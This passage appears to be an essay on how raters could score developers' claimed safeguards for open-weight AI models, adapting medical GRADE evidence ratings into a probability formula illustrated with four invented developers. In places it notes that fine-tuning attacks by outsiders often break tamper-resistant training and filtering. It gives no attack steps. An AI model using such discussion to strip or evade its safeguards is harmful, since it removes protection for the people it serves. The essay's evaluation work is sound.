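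Much of this also applies to AI safeguards. Training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, resembles a controlled trial. A low score from a single filtered model is more like a case series, a study in which every patient had the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues almost always rate evidence from such studies as very low certainty because they have no comparison group.

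They make an exception for harms that rarely occur without the treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy gave a trustworthy figure for bowel perforations without a control group, since bowels rarely perforate on their own. Similarly, if a model refused dangerous requests before fine-tuning and answers them afterwards, that shows the safeguard broke without comparison to a second model. Showing that a safeguard held does require a comparison with an unprotected model, because the attack might have been too weak to work on any model.

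GRADE users also become suspicious when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, since companies may not publish disappointing ones. A rater has the same reason to discount a developer's lone successful test. Guyatt and colleagues note that one study can be more prone to bias on some outcomes than on others. Similarly, a developer's test may be good evidence that a filter lowered a model's biology score at release but weak evidence that the reduction will last.

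### A formula for credit

A rater can turn these judgments into points by estimating three probabilities and multiplying them by the safeguard's full value, V:

credit = V × P(practice) × P(effect, given the practice) × P(survival, given the effect)

P(practice) is the probability that the developer did what it claims. The next term is the probability that this work, if done, lowered the dangerous ability. The last is the probability that the reduction, if there was one, survives a stated attack that is the same for every developer. If only safeguards that meet all three conditions should receive the full points, the formula gives the average points a developer with this evidence deserves.

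In this example, four invented developers each have a safeguard worth 10 points. Elm says it has a safeguard but gives no evidence. Fir publishes its method and its own test results. Hazel's safeguard survives an attack by outsiders, and Larch's doesn't. The probabilities are illustrative. For simplicity, the rule that requires independent results gives full marks to a safeguard that survives such an attack.

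| Developer | Probabilities | Credit for stated practice | Credit only after an independent attack | Evidence discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Fir | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 5.32 |
| Hazel | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 6.84 |
| Larch | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.76 |

If developers get credit for stated practice, Larch scores the same 10 points as Hazel, even though outsiders have broken Larch's defence. If they get credit only after independent results, Fir scores zero, the same as Larch, although Fir's safeguard may well work. The discount gives all four developers different scores.

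It also gives some developers a reason to avoid outside testing. If Fir volunteers for an independent attack, it will score about 6.84 points if its safeguard survives and 0.76 if it breaks. Fir already has 5.32, so volunteering raises its expected score only if it thinks the chance of survival is above 75 percent. For Elm, the threshold is only 16 percent. A developer gains less from outside testing when the rater gives more credit for the developer's own tests. Fir can't stop people attacking public weights, but it can decline to help them or to pay for the work.

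### How far the ranking depends on the inputs

Other raters might choose quite different probabilities. The next table gives each developer a pessimistic and an optimistic set.

| Developer | Pessimistic inputs | Score | Optimistic inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 4.41 |
| Fir | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 2.16 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.85 | 7.57 |
| Hazel | 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 4.08 | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 8.46 |
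| Larch | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 1.78 |

Fir and Hazel score higher than Larch throughout these ranges, but the order of every other pair can reverse. The ranges are wide partly because errors in the inputs compound. Lowering each of Fir's original inputs by 0.1 cuts its score by a third, from 5.32 to 3.57.

The right probability depends heavily on the type of safeguard. For tamper-resistant training, a 70 percent chance of survival after a developer's own test is far too high, because outsiders have broken so many such defences. At 10 percent, Fir would score 0.76, the same as Larch. For data filtering, 70 percent might be reasonable against an attack of a few dozen steps, but not against one long enough to teach the model the missing subject.

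Low survival rates can also produce an odd ranking. If the rater gives Elm's untested defence a 5 percent chance of surviving, Elm scores about 0.18 and falls below Larch, whose defence is known to have failed. This happens mainly because the rater still gave Larch's broken defence a 10 percent chance, twice Elm's, though Larch also gets some advantage from having shown that it did the work and that the work had an effect. Lowering Larch's chance to 2 percent reduces its score to 0.15 and puts it back below Elm.

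If Hazel's safeguard is a filter, surviving an attack doesn't directly show that the filtering took place, so the rater needs a reason to set Hazel's P(practice) at 0.95 instead of the 0.7 they gave Elm. At 0.7, Hazel would score 5.04 and fall behind Fir.

Whether the attack result justifies the higher figure depends on how often an unfiltered model would pass the same test. Suppose that a filtered model passes 25 percent of the time and an unfiltered one 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, a pass raises the chance that Hazel filtered its data from 70 percent to:

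(0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.02) ≈ 97 percent

If Hazel's model is so weak at biology that it would pass 25 percent of the time even without a filter, the pass leaves the chance at 70 percent. The comparison with an unprotected model therefore affects all three probabilities.

### Penalties for refuted claims

Even with a discount, Elm gains 1.75 points if its statement is false and nobody finds out. Talk is less cheap if the rater also takes points away for false claims. Suppose that a false claim earns s points when people believe it and costs L points when someone exposes it, which happens with probability q. The average gain from lying is:

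(1 − q) × s − q × L

Lying lowers a developer's expected score when q, the chance of exposure, is greater than s/(s + L), where s is the number of points the claim earns and L is the penalty if the lie is exposed. For a claim worth 5 points, a penalty of 5 deters lying only if the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. A penalty of 20 lowers this threshold to 20 percent. Without a penalty, lying raises the expected score unless exposure is certain.

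The discount makes the penalty more effective because a liar has less to gain. If a bare statement earned the full 10 points, a 5-point penalty would deter lying only if the chance of exposure was above 67 percent. If the statement earns 1.75 points, the same penalty deters lying when the chance of exposure is at least 26 percent.

False claims about filtering are hard to expose, so deterring them can take a very large penalty. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the penalty for a false claim worth 5 points would have to exceed 95 points. Random audits would raise the chance to 10 percent if the rater audited one developer in five and each audit caught a false claim half the time. The penalty could then fall to just over 45 points, which is still a lot to subtract for one item in a score out of 100. The rater could instead withdraw the developer's whole grade, or give no credit for its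 unsupported statements for several years.

Developers might respond by refusing audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company denies access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They also recommend a fair process for settling disputes. A rater could apply this by lowering P(practice). If an unexplained refusal lowered Elm's P(practice) from 0.7 to 0.4, its score would drop from 1.75 to 1.

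Large penalties can also silence honest developers. Suppose a developer sincerely believes its safeguard will last but accepts that outsiders have a 30 percent chance of breaking it. If a broken safeguard counts as a refuted claim, a 5-point claim would gain the developer 2 points on average with a penalty of 5, but with a penalty of 20 it would lose the developer 2.5 points on average, so the developer would do better to say nothing. Outsiders break tamper-resistant training so often that even the smaller penalty would discourage most claims about it. That would reduce exaggeration, but researchers would learn less about what developers had tried.

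Raters can avoid most of this problem by reserving penalties for false statements about what a developer did or measured, since the developer knows those facts. If a safeguard later breaks, it should lose its credit for durability, as Larch's did, but the developer should not be penalized further. A developer that accurately reported that its safeguard survived 1,000 steps of fine-tuning has not made a false claim if someone else breaks it with 10,000. Developers should have a chance to correct honest factual mistakes before any penalty applies.

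Another option is to let a developer state the probability p that its safeguard will survive the rater's attack. The developer gains 5 × (2p − p²) points if the safeguard survives and loses 5 × p² if it breaks. A developer that believes the chance is 30 percent gains an average of 0.45 points by saying so, but loses an average of 2 by claiming certainty. Forecasters call this a proper scoring rule because people do best on average by stating their real beliefs. It works only for claims that the rater will test.

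### Are the probabilities just invented?

Nobody has a long enough record of checked claims to calculate these probabilities, so a rater would have to start with judgment. The other two rules also involve assumptions. A rater that gives full credit for stated practice in effect sets all three probabilities to 1, and one that waits for independent results gives every untested safeguard a value of zero. With the discount, the rater's assumptions are at least explicit, so people can dispute them.

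A rater could also check its assumptions over time. Of the safeguards it gave a 70 percent chance of survival, about 70 percent should survive when outsiders attack them. This would take many tests, because with only 20 safeguards, anywhere from 10 to 18 could plausibly survive even if the 70 percent figure were right.

A score of 5.32 would suggest much more accuracy than the inputs allow. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the risk remaining after mitigation are more uncertain for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that developers should reflect this in their reports. A rater could publish a range, such as 2 to 8 for Fir, or use broad bands like GRADE's. For example, scores below 2 could count as "little support", those from 2 to 6 as "some support" and higher ones as "strong support". Elm and Larch would then fall in the same band, so the rater should add that Elm's safeguard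 is untested and Larch's is broken. Bands also exaggerate small differences near a boundary, which is a reason to publish the range as well.

### When raters disagree

Experience in medicine suggests trained people will often disagree about the strength of evidence. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had two experienced assessors independently apply GRADE to three medical reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For the overall quality of evidence, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. They could not calculate kappa for the third, where the assessors gave the same overall rating 58 percent of the time.

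Later evidence suggests somewhat better agreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* concludes from several studies that agreement on overall GRADE scores probably ranges from fair to substantial, depending partly on assessors' experience. Still, a rater scoring AI safeguards has less guidance and far fewer studies to work from than a medical reviewer.

Written rules can help assessors agree. In two of the three reviews, Hartling and colleagues' assessors agreed well on whether the studies' results were consistent, and they relied heavily on a standard statistic with rough cut-offs where they could. They agreed poorly in all three reviews about precision, for which they often lacked an accepted threshold. A rater could publish a starting probability for each kind of evidence and a list of reasons for changing it. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess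 the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) describes a partly automated version of GRADE, designed to help assessors agree more closely, especially less experienced ones.

Some disagreement will remain. Guyatt and colleagues found that some review teams classed a study as seriously prone to bias after one fault, while others required two or three. They see no definitive way to set the threshold and advise teams to state and explain their choice.

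Publishing the three probabilities separately would show where reviewers disagree and which tests would help. One reviewer might give Fir 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 and another 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8. Both scores are 3.8 points, but the first reviewer mainly doubts that the safeguard will last, which a fine-tuning attack could test. The second doubts that it had much effect to begin with, which a comparison with an unfiltered model could test. The Future of Life Institute currently averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers of its index can't see these differences. A rater could publish the reviewers' estimates without their names.

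### Cheap evidence and expensive audits

Developers will look for the easiest way to gain points. If Elm published a detailed description of its filter, the rater might raise P(practice) from 0.7 to 0.9. That would raise Elm's score to 2.25 and put it in the "some support" band, although nobody would have learned more about whether the filter worked. A developer could also run an easy test, or hire an outside organisation to approve one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

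The rater should look at the content of the evidence as well as its type. It could require a real test for any score above the lowest band, and treat tests weaker than the rater's own standard attack as no evidence that a model can withstand that attack. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming those a company has chosen. They also warn against letting companies shop around for favourable auditors.

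Strong evidence is expensive, which favours large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A small developer with an excellent filter might never be able to pay for an audit that a larger competitor could easily afford.

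Mougan and colleagues want regulators to consider both a company's size and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. By that standard, a small developer that can't afford an auditor deserves more help than a large one that kept no records of its filtering. The help should be money or free testing, not higher probabilities for the developer's claims, because people who download a small company's model face the same danger if its safeguard fails.

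### Scores that expire

Evidence gets weaker with age. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions remain valid only while their assumptions hold, and that certificates lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, such as a new model version. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

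A released model's weights stay the same, but attacks on them improve and computing gets cheaper. A rater could therefore date each result and lower its credit as it ages without a retest. If nobody retests Hazel's safeguard within a year, for instance, its chance of survival might fall from 0.8 to 0.7, lowering its score from 6.84 to about 5.99. A new attack that broke the safeguard would lower the score at once.

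A successful attack can also be evidence about models that nobody has attacked. If Fir used the same tamper-resistance method as Larch, the rater should lower the estimated chance that Fir's defence will hold when Larch's breaks. Lowering that estimate from 0.7 to 0.2 would leave Fir with 1.52 points. Fir could recover the lost credit by showing that its version withstands the same attack.
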